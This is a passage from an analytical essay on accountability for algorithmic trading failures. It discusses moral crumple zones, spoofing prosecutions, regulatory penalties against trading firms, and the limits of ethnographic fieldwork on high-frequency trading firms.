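Recruitment suggests the same. Trading firms such as Optiver and Jane Street hire graduates as "quantitative traders", a title that would have puzzled a broker in a Chicago trading pit. ThinkAdvisor's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025) notes that when prosecutors charged Richard Ho, a trader formerly at the trading firm Headlands Technologies, in January 2025, they accused him of stealing source code. Titles are weak evidence of authority, though, since a firm can call someone a trader without letting them make any decisions.

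The idea of a larger team fits ATD very well, because its trader-programmers had the ideas, wrote the code and pressed the red button. It also fits a firm where quants and traders work out a strategy together and share the profit. It fits less well where traders and developers are not allowed to see each other's work, because they cannot discuss the strategy and so cannot judge it together. It hardly fits the compliance officers who sat in one firm's trading room. They had no view on whether the price would rise. Their job was to be able to say no to people who did, and they could make a trader justify a change to an algorithm.

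## Who is blamed when a supervised algorithm fails

When a quant designs an algorithm, a compliance officer approves it and a trader watches it run, any of them could take the blame if it fails. Elish (2019) warns in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the blame may fall on the person nearest the machine, even if that person barely controlled it. The human operator then protects the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

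### Where crumple zones form

Elish's main examples come from nuclear power and aviation. In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island plant shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. They could not see the water level directly and inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also put up with a faulty filter for weeks. Yet within two weeks of the accident, the Los Angeles Times blamed mainly human error in a front-page headline.

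A more recent example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software misidentified her, and the car's built-in automatic braking was off whenever Uber's software was driving. The safety driver was looking down. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but they charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while its screen showed the technician that no dose had gone through. The public learned of the accidents almost two years after the first one, and by then investigators had already faulted the manufacturer. Elish concludes that crumple zones tend to form soon after a well-publicized accident. Blame also depends on what the operator could see. The staff at Three Mile Island knew that something was wrong but lacked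 the information or authority to fix it, whereas the Therac-25 technicians had no sign of a fault except patients' complaints of pain.

A supervising trader can easily be in the same position as the Three Mile Island operators, because he sees the losses but may not know the code. However, Elish studied public perceptions of blame, mostly in the United States, not legal liability. A trading case supports her idea only if nobody intended the harm, the person blamed had little control, and someone with more control escaped blame.

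### Bugs, predation or manipulation

People have to agree on what happened before anyone can assign blame. Seyfert's article *Bugs, predations or manipulations?* examines how people in the business explain irregular trading patterns. According to Lange and colleagues' summary, different people may see the same pattern as an error, as predation or as manipulation. More information would not always settle the disagreement, because they also use different tools to study the market and approach it with different attitudes, such as suspicion or worry.

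Suppose an algorithm places and cancels 5,000 orders for a share in one second. If a coding mistake made it repeat an instruction, blame depends on who tested it and who was watching. If someone designed it to mislead other traders, blame depends on who intended that. If it was probing for a large buyer to trade ahead of, critics may call it predatory, but it may not have broken any rule. The trader at the screen could therefore be judged careless, criminal or blameless, depending on which explanation people accept.

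A firm would rather admit to a bug than to manipulation, but people also wrote the faulty code and decided to run it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) warns that once people have blamed a computer, they tend to underestimate the part humans played. This is the opposite of a crumple zone, where a person takes the blame for a machine's failure.

Lange and colleagues ask a similar question about Navinder Sarao, the London trader whom the US government linked to the Flash Crash of 2010. They ask whether he was a villain or someone whose small actions happened to set off a much larger event. In 2016 he pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud, which established that he tried to deceive other traders but not that he caused the crash.

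### Who feels responsible, and who can be found

Lenglet found that traders at a brokerage felt less responsible for trades they made through algorithms, but Borch and Lange found that high-frequency traders felt responsible for what their algorithms did. Both could be right, because brokers often carry out a client's decision with software that someone else wrote, while many high-frequency traders designed the strategy themselves.

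These feelings are a poor guide to who deserves blame. A trader can feel guilty about a fault he could not have noticed, or feel no guilt about one he ignored.

Firms can also organize their work so that blame is easier to assign. One of Lange's informants said dividing work into compartments made it simpler to comply with regulations, because heads of trading could hold one person responsible if something went wrong. But Lange also mentions that people may prefer not to know things, because nobody can hold them accountable for what they did not know.

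Both could happen at the same firm. If a developer breaks the component that counts trades, the records will identify him within minutes, but they will not show that his managers never told him what the component was for. The developer is then in the crumple zone, and the managers can say that they did not know the details.

### Deliberate deception

Most of the best-known prosecutions are poor tests of Elish's idea because they concern deliberate manipulation. *The Mysterious Ethics of High-Frequency Trading* (Cooper, Davis and Van Vliet, 2016) describes banning deception as a recent trend in regulating this kind of trading.

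Michael Coscia, who ran the New Jersey firm Panther Energy Trading, used two programs in 2011 that placed a small order on one side of the market and large orders on the other. If he wanted to buy, the large offers to sell made it look as if the price was about to fall, so other traders sold to him more cheaply. The programs cancelled the large orders after a fraction of a second, or as soon as part of one traded, and then did the same in reverse to sell. He made about $1.4 million in roughly three months.

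Coscia's programmer testified that Coscia had asked for the large orders to work like a decoy. On CME, about 36 percent of his small orders traded, compared with 0.08 percent of the large ones. In November 2015 a Chicago jury found him guilty in the first criminal trial under a 2010 ban on spoofing, and he received a three-year prison sentence. He had commissioned the programs, run them and kept the profit, so the person punished was the one who had been in control. The software's rules for cancelling orders strengthened the case against him because they were evidence of his plan.

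The trial of Jitesh Thakkar was a closer test, because another man used the software he had written. His company built a program for Sarao with a function that kept moving an order to the back of the queue at its price, which made the order less likely to trade. Sarao paid the company $24,200 and decided how to use the program.

US prosecutors charged Thakkar in 2018 with conspiracy and with helping Sarao to spoof. Sarao testified for the government at the trial in 2019. The judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy, the jury could not agree on the other charges, and prosecutors dropped them. Thakkar's company later paid $72,600 to settle a civil case. Sarao had to pay more than $38 million and was sentenced to time served and a year of home confinement. Sarao, who had chosen to deceive the market, received the heavier penalty, but Thakkar spent more than a year facing a possible prison sentence.

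In Norway, the accused were outsiders who had exploited a firm's algorithm. Two day traders, Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby, noticed that a market-making algorithm in Oslo, owned by Timber Hill, part of the American firm Interactive Brokers, raised its prices by the same amount after every purchase, however small. In a hypothetical example, a trader who owned 10,000 shares could buy ten more in each of ten trades. If each trade raised the algorithm's price by 0.05 kroner, he could then sell his original 10,000 shares to it for 0.50 kroner more each, an extra 5,000 kroner.

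A court convicted both men of market manipulation in 2010, but Norway's Supreme Court acquitted them in 2012. They had really bought and sold the shares, whereas Coscia cancelled his large orders. Timber Hill controlled the algorithm and lost money to the two men, but it faced no charges.

Jakob Arnoldi's *Computer Algorithms, Market Manipulation and the Institutionalization of High Frequency Trading* (2016) argues that regulators increasingly punish people who mislead trading algorithms, even when a human would see through the trick at once. The law then protects a technology that is easy to fool. Elish describes a similar protection, but here the blame fell on the algorithm's opponents rather than its operators. The acquittal shows that courts do not always protect the technology in this way.

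### Failed supervision

When an algorithm or its controls fail without anyone meaning to deceive the market, the penalty usually falls on the firm. Under CME's guidance on disruptive trading, an accidental order does not break the rule against disruptive practices, but it may count as conduct detrimental to the exchange. Another rule penalizes failing to supervise employees and agents diligently.

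In November 2011 CME fined the Chicago firm Infinium Capital Management $850,000 for malfunctions in 2009 and 2010, one of which disturbed the oil futures market. Infinium's staff had launched and supervised the algorithms, but the firm paid the fine. The table compares this case with six regulatory penalties for faulty trading systems or weak controls on orders.

| Firm | Year of penalty | What the firm paid | Individuals penalized |
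|---|---|---|---|
| Infinium | 2011 | $850,000 | None |
| Knight Capital | 2013 | $12 million | None |
| Everbright Securities | 2013 | 523 million yuan | Four managers |
| Wedbush Securities | 2014 | $2.44 million | Two executives |
| Goldman Sachs | 2015 | $7 million | None |
| Merrill Lynch | 2016 | $12.5 million | None |
| Citigroup (London) | 2024 | £61.6 million | None |

All seven firms paid penalties, but individuals paid in only two cases. None of the penalties fell on a junior trader or a programmer. These are prominent cases, not a random sample, so smaller disciplinary notices might show a different pattern.

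The Everbright case also involved more than failed supervision. On August 16, 2013, faulty software at the Chinese broker bought 7.27 billion yuan of shares by mistake. Before telling the public, people at the firm decided to sell share-index futures to protect it. The regulator treated those sales as insider trading and banned four managers from the industry for life for them, not for the software error. One of the four, Yang Jianbo, ran the department where the error happened. He sued the regulator and lost.

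Wedbush is therefore the only case in which individuals were penalized for weak supervision alone. The firm had let customers send orders to the market without adequate controls, and the two executives were responsible for that business. Blame moved up the hierarchy, which is nearly the reverse of a crumple zone.

One reason is that the American rule on market access, which the SEC applied to Knight, requires the broker to have controls. Another is that a licensed firm with money and records is an easier target than a trader. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023), by contrast, describes a concern that operators in fields such as healthcare become "liability sinks", partly because the nearest person is the easiest to sue. Regulators also take months or years to investigate, and by then there are other explanations besides the early story about one person's mistake.

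### Blame inside the firm

Public penalties don't show what firms do to their own staff. After a programming error sent thousands of mispriced options orders to exchanges in August 2013, Goldman Sachs put four senior technology employees on leave, according to press reports, almost two years before the SEC fined the bank. Citigroup also put the trader who entered its mistaken order on leave, Bloomberg reported. Both firms acted soon after the errors, when Elish expects crumple zones to form.

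A firm may put someone on leave to keep them away from its systems while it investigates, not to punish them. But a person can lose a bonus, a job or a reputation without any public record. Elish's idea may therefore describe what happens inside trading firms better than what happens in courts and tribunals. Personnel files could show whether traders and programmers lost more than the managers who had approved the controls, but firms keep those files private.

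*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that rules requiring a person to watch an algorithm shift responsibility from agency leaders and software suppliers to frontline staff. Officials can praise an algorithm for being better than people, then point to human oversight when critics ask about its errors. The EU's rule on algorithmic trading carries less of this risk because it requires both the trader and an independent risk function to watch the algorithm, so the trader should not be the only person held accountable.

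In the Two Sigma cases, the firm paid for weak supervision and an individual faces charges of intentional fraud. But a firm can also be accused of intending harm. In July 2025 India's securities regulator accused Jane Street of manipulating share indexes, which the firm denied, and impounded about 48 billion rupees (more than $560 million). The regulator's order named Jane Street's companies, not the traders who had made the trades.

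### When a supervisor deserves blame

Supervising traders can still be responsible for an algorithm's failure. Elish accepts that society has to hold people accountable because it cannot hold machines accountable. If the job includes catching the designers' mistakes, as Seyfert thinks, a trader who sees an algorithm doing something clearly wrong and leaves it running has failed at the job, even if someone else wrote the bad code.

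How much blame a supervising trader gets should depend on what he could know and do. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* considers it unfair to hold an operator morally responsible if the conditions for responsibility are missing. Reasonable conditions for a trader are that he had a sign of the fault, understood it or should have, and had the authority and time to stop the algorithm. The Citigroup trader met most of these, since the last window showed the correct total and he could have cancelled the order. A trader whose screen shows a false position of zero meets fewer, but he can still be at fault if he sees unexplained losses and does nothing.

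Personal blame can make supervisors more careful, but it can also distort their decisions. Suppose an unstopped fault would cost the firm $10 million and a needless stop would cost it $200,000. The firm should want the trader to stop the algorithm whenever the chance of a real fault is above about 2 percent. If the trader expects to lose $500,000 in pay for missing a fault and only $1,000 for a needless stop, it is in his interest to stop the algorithm at about 0.2 percent. If a needless stop would instead cost him $50,000, it is in his interest to wait until the chance is about 9 percent.

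A trader's caution therefore depends on which mistake his managers punish more. Managers could reduce this distortion by judging his decision on what he knew at the time rather than on how much money the firm lost. To do that, they need a record of what his screens showed and whom he called, made before anyone knows the day's result.

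## How far the fieldwork can be trusted

Researchers rarely get a record of what a trader saw or whom he called, so they depend on what they can watch at the desk and what people tell them. Firms control much of their access, which has narrowed with automation. Zaloom worked on a trading floor and trained as a trader, and Beunza and Stark visited one trading room for 60 half-days. Souleles found no way to take part in the work of the options desk he watched, and Min and Borch visited Tyler Capital three times, for a couple of days each time.

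The table compares one older study of screen traders with five from the age of algorithms.

| Study | Fieldwork | Firms observed | Interviews | Time on site | Markets | What the researchers could not see or show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knorr Cetina and Bruegger | From 1996 | A Zurich bank, with a check at a second | 90 tapes | 12 months part-time, then 36 days | Currencies | Trading outside Zurich |
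| Borch and colleagues | Spring 2014 | One on Wall Street | 22 traders, more than 40 others | Six weeks | HFT | The pits, which they knew from books |
| Lange | Published 2016 | Five | 82 | A few hours to six weeks per firm | HFT | Displays of running algorithms and, at first, the busiest hours |
| Seyfert | 2014 to 2016 | 25 visited | About 50 people | No total given | Mostly HFT | Restricted desks; he could not publish screen layouts |
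| Min and Borch | 2017 to 2020 | Tyler Capital | 189 across the industry, 23 at Tyler | Three short visits | Mainly futures | The 2017 outage, which came before their first interview |
| *Why would you buy an electric car on jetski friday* | February and May 2019 | One team at one firm | 184 across the project, 69 by Souleles | Four weeks | Options on US shares | Who was on the other side of the trades |

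### Restricted views and merged firms

When Lange began her fieldwork, she could not watch trading during the busiest hours, usually before noon. Traders probably step in most often when the market is busy, so she may have missed the interventions that matter most for supervision. She described the first trading room she visited as calm and quiet, which may partly reflect when she was there.

She was also the only woman in any of the firms and, by her own account, the person who knew least about coding and finance. Traders may have hidden more from her, or explained things to her that a colleague would have taken for granted.

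To protect the traders' identities, Lange combined many settings and interviews into one account, which makes it hard to tell which features occur together. Suppose three of her five firms divided their code between teams, and three were slow to find faults. The merged account would read the same whether all three firms that divided their code were slow or only one was, but only the first case would suggest that dividing the code slows people down.

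Lange does not claim to generalize across the firms. She follows an approach from the sociology of science that treats people's accounts as evidence of how they make sense of their work, not as reliable reports of what they did. Under this approach, a trader's "I don't know" is interesting whether or not it is true, but we would have to know it was true before using it as evidence that the trader could not have diagnosed a fault.

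Borch and Lange's study of traders' emotions has a different weakness in that it treats how-to books and fieldwork as one body of evidence. A trader who praises discipline in an interview may be repeating advice he read in a handbook. The study's finding that some traders left their desks to avoid tinkering is more convincing because it describes what traders did rather than an ideal they admired.

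### A firm with a reputation to build

Tyler Capital let Min and Borch use its name, which is rare in this kind of research. The two researchers suggest it did so because its managers saw the firm as a leader in risk management and hoped to set a standard for the industry. Such a firm benefits from a published account of its careful response to an emergency.

One reason to trust the fieldwork is that Tyler gave the researchers access cards and every document they asked for, including incident reports. They felt no pressure to flatter the firm, though they concede that naming it could make criticism less comfortable. But the main incident in their article began with a ship's anchor and was not the fault of anyone at Tyler, so it tested the firm's openness less than an error by one of its own traders would have.

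Min and Borch think Tyler had probably gone further than most firms in adopting high-reliability practices. The case therefore shows what a careful firm can do but provides little evidence about the average firm.

The other firms were also unrepresentative of finance. The firms Seyfert studied were mostly small, and all the traders he talked to were men, as were all seven on the options desk. These studies can't show whether women supervise algorithms differently, and they are weak evidence about a bank with thousands of staff.

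The ethnographies also contain little about markets where HFT is less common. MacKenzie, Hardie and colleagues, in *Why Hasn't High-Frequency Trading Swept the Board?*, contrast two ways of organizing trading. One combines HFT with open, anonymous order books, and the other depends on the distinction between dealers and their clients. A supervisor in the second kind of market may have to worry about offending a client, a problem that a firm trading anonymously for itself does not have.

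### 950 interviews or 213

Many of the papers come from Copenhagen Business School, where Borch led a project called AlgoFinance, whose members included Souleles, Min and Hansen. Hansen and Borch report 182 interviews, as does *The Stack Inversion*, a paper on how people build and run automated trading systems. Souleles reports 184, Min and Borch 189, and Borch's later work on machine learning 213.

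These figures probably describe one collection of interviews that grew over time, so the true total may be close to 213, not the 950 they add up to. Sharing interviews is normal in a large project, and it allowed Min and Borch to compare Tyler with other firms. But it also means several papers can repeat the same accidental bias.

If a round of interviews has a 20 percent chance of giving researchers a particular wrong impression because of whom they happened to meet, the chance that three separate rounds would all do so is 0.8 percent. If three papers use the same round, the chance that all three reflect that impression is still 20 percent.

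The earlier Copenhagen work overlaps too. Lange's longest visit lasted six weeks, and she was one of the three researchers who followed a Wall Street firm for six weeks in 2014. These were probably the same six weeks, so the quiet trading room that both papers describe may be the same one.

Seyfert did his own fieldwork, but he is not fully independent of Lange. The two of them and Marc Lenglet wrote *Cultures of High-Frequency Trading*, the introduction to a 2016 journal issue that contained articles by both Lange and Seyfert. Close collaborators may come to notice the same things. Even so, their findings sometimes differ. Some of the firms Seyfert studied announced trades with sounds, while those Lange studied did not. This is probably because firms differ, which is a good reason not to treat either study as representative of the whole industry.

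Agreement between studies is stronger evidence when the studies are independent. MacKenzie's group interviewed 321 market participants. The British government's Foresight Project interviewed senior people in computer-based trading, who stressed that informal communication helps firms deal with outages. Reader, who analysed written reports of near misses instead of conducting interviews, also found that teamwork often caught errors. Interviews and written reports have different weaknesses, so they are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. However, the Foresight interviewees were describing their own industry and had an interest in making it sound well run.

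### When nobody can see the whole algorithm

Researchers have answered some of these criticisms by questioning what an ethnographer should expect to see. Lange and colleagues do this by describing algorithms as "objects of ignorance". An ethnographer can watch a broker shout, but neither she nor the supervising trader can watch an algorithm's calculations.

They therefore classify algorithms by how people interpret them, using two terms from the philosopher Michel Serres. A "quasi-object" is a thing that organizes the people around it, as a ball does in a game. A "quasi-subject" is closer to a participant. When an algorithm loses money, a trader who thinks of it as a tool will probably look for a wrong setting, while one who thinks of it as a participant may ask what it is trying to do.

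If a trader supervises an algorithm without seeing its code, a researcher can study how he does it without seeing the code either. This is a good reply to the complaint that ethnographers do not read the code. Christin, a communication scholar at Stanford, describes researchers making a similar move, from trying to "open up" algorithms to studying the long chains of people and technologies around them. *The Stack Inversion* likewise warns against "algo-centrism", or paying too much attention to the algorithm itself.

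The reply is weaker when the researcher's ignorance has a different cause from the trader's. Lange did not have permission to see the displays of running algorithms, although the traders could see them. Her study therefore lacks evidence about those displays, and calling the algorithm an object of ignorance does not supply it.

Souleles (2018), in *How to Study People Who Do Not Want to be Studied*, discusses the problem of permission. The subtitle uses the term "studying up", which anthropologists use for research on people with more power than the researcher. The ethics are awkward because they differ for a firm and its employees. A trading firm's decisions affect pension funds and other investors who never agreed to them, so its wish for privacy should not alone decide whether it is studied. But traders who talk without permission could lose their jobs, and they need protection even if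 their employer does not deserve it. Anonymity gives them some protection but makes the account harder to check.

A researcher who cannot spend long periods inside a trading firm must also decide what other evidence is adequate. Souleles's project combined interviews, visits, industry events and computer simulations of markets, a mix he considers typical of research on financiers. Combining methods helps if one makes up for another's weakness, but interviews and industry events share a weakness because people at both want to make a good impression. A simulation can show what would happen if traders behaved in a certain way, but not whether they behave that way.

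His four weeks on the options desk come closest to overcoming the problem. He spent nine or ten hours a day there and filled about 1,000 pages, mostly with dialogue. The traders occasionally joked that he was secretly a regulator, and sometimes made sure he wrote down a point they thought important. As far as he could tell, they traded as usual. Keeping up a performance for that long while trading would be hard, but he had no record of how they behaved before he arrived.

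### Counting what traders do

Ethnography is good at showing routines, such as the order in which a trader checks the windows on his screen, and what events mean to traders, such as why a siren makes one look up. It also uncovers workarounds not found in manuals, like leaving the desk to avoid changing a setting. It is poor at measuring how often traders make mistakes or override a limit.

Length of stay is part of the problem. Suppose a researcher spends six weeks, or 30 trading days, at a firm and never sees anyone use the kill switch. If the firm used it on a fraction *p* of days, independently of each other, the chance of seeing none would be:

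(1 − p)³⁰

If the firm uses the kill switch on 9.5 percent of trading days, or about twice a month, the researcher still has a 5 percent chance of never seeing it used during the visit. The researcher therefore cannot confidently rule out that rate. A fault that happens once a year on average has only about an 11 percent chance of occurring during the visit.

Firms' own records could answer many of these questions, though each would leave something out.

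| Record | What it could show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Every parameter change, with the time, the user, both values and the day's profit so far | Whether traders change settings more often after losses than after equal gains | The urge to change a setting that a trader resisted |
| Every use of the kill switch, with the time of the first alert | How long people take to stop an algorithm, and how often nothing was wrong | Stops that someone considered and rejected |
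| Every override of a soft limit | How often traders override, and how many of those orders were mistakes | Whether the trader read the warning |
| Every alert and the response to it | How many alerts are false, and whether responses slow late in a shift | A warning that a colleague shouted across the room |

Researchers could use the first record to directly test Borch and Lange's claim that traders struggle not to over-adjust. They could also replay the market with the old settings to estimate how much each change made or lost. But the record would look the same whether a trader never felt tempted to change the settings or had to leave the room to resist, so researchers would still need to talk to the traders.

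Some of these records already exist. Regulators could describe the Citigroup error almost second by second because they had the firm's data. They usually examine such data after a failure, though, so their investigations reveal little about the thousands of overrides that may have done no harm. Tyler's incident reports covered smaller events, but Min and Borch discuss only a few examples and do not publish a count.

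Under the German labelling rule that Coombs studied, each firm decided for itself which changes were "material", so counts of changes at different firms may not be comparable, even if the logs are complete.

### Old fieldwork in a new market

By December 2026, the Wall Street fieldwork was more than twelve years old, Seyfert's was at least ten, and Souleles's was seven. Most of the trading that Lange and Seyfert observed took place before the EU rules of January 2018, which required a kill switch and independent monitoring. A firm that gave one trader sole charge of an algorithm in 2015 may have had to change that arrangement since.

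The technology has also changed. In ScienceNordic, Borch dates the spread of machine learning in trading from the mid-2010s, when Seyfert was finishing his visits. Seyfert's trader could at least hope that someone at the firm knew the rules his algorithm followed. Of the studies in the table, only Min and Borch's focuses on a firm whose software develops its own strategies, and they visited only three times.

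The need for supervision may also rise and fall over time. Seyfert found almost no trading without close human attention, but he notes that his fieldwork began no earlier than 2012. He thinks more fully automated systems may have succeeded before 2009, until the advantages of being early faded and firms needed more complex systems. His finding may therefore describe only one period in the competition between firms. If newer software can handle that complexity alone, close supervision could become rarer again.

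Borch's *Trading Beyond Understanding* is the newest major work, but its fieldwork goes back more than a decade (University of Copenhagen, 2026), so some of its evidence is probably as old as the papers. On the publisher's page, MacKenzie praises the book by writing that "there is no directly competing work", which also means that nobody outside Copenhagen has yet done a comparable study that could confirm or contradict it.
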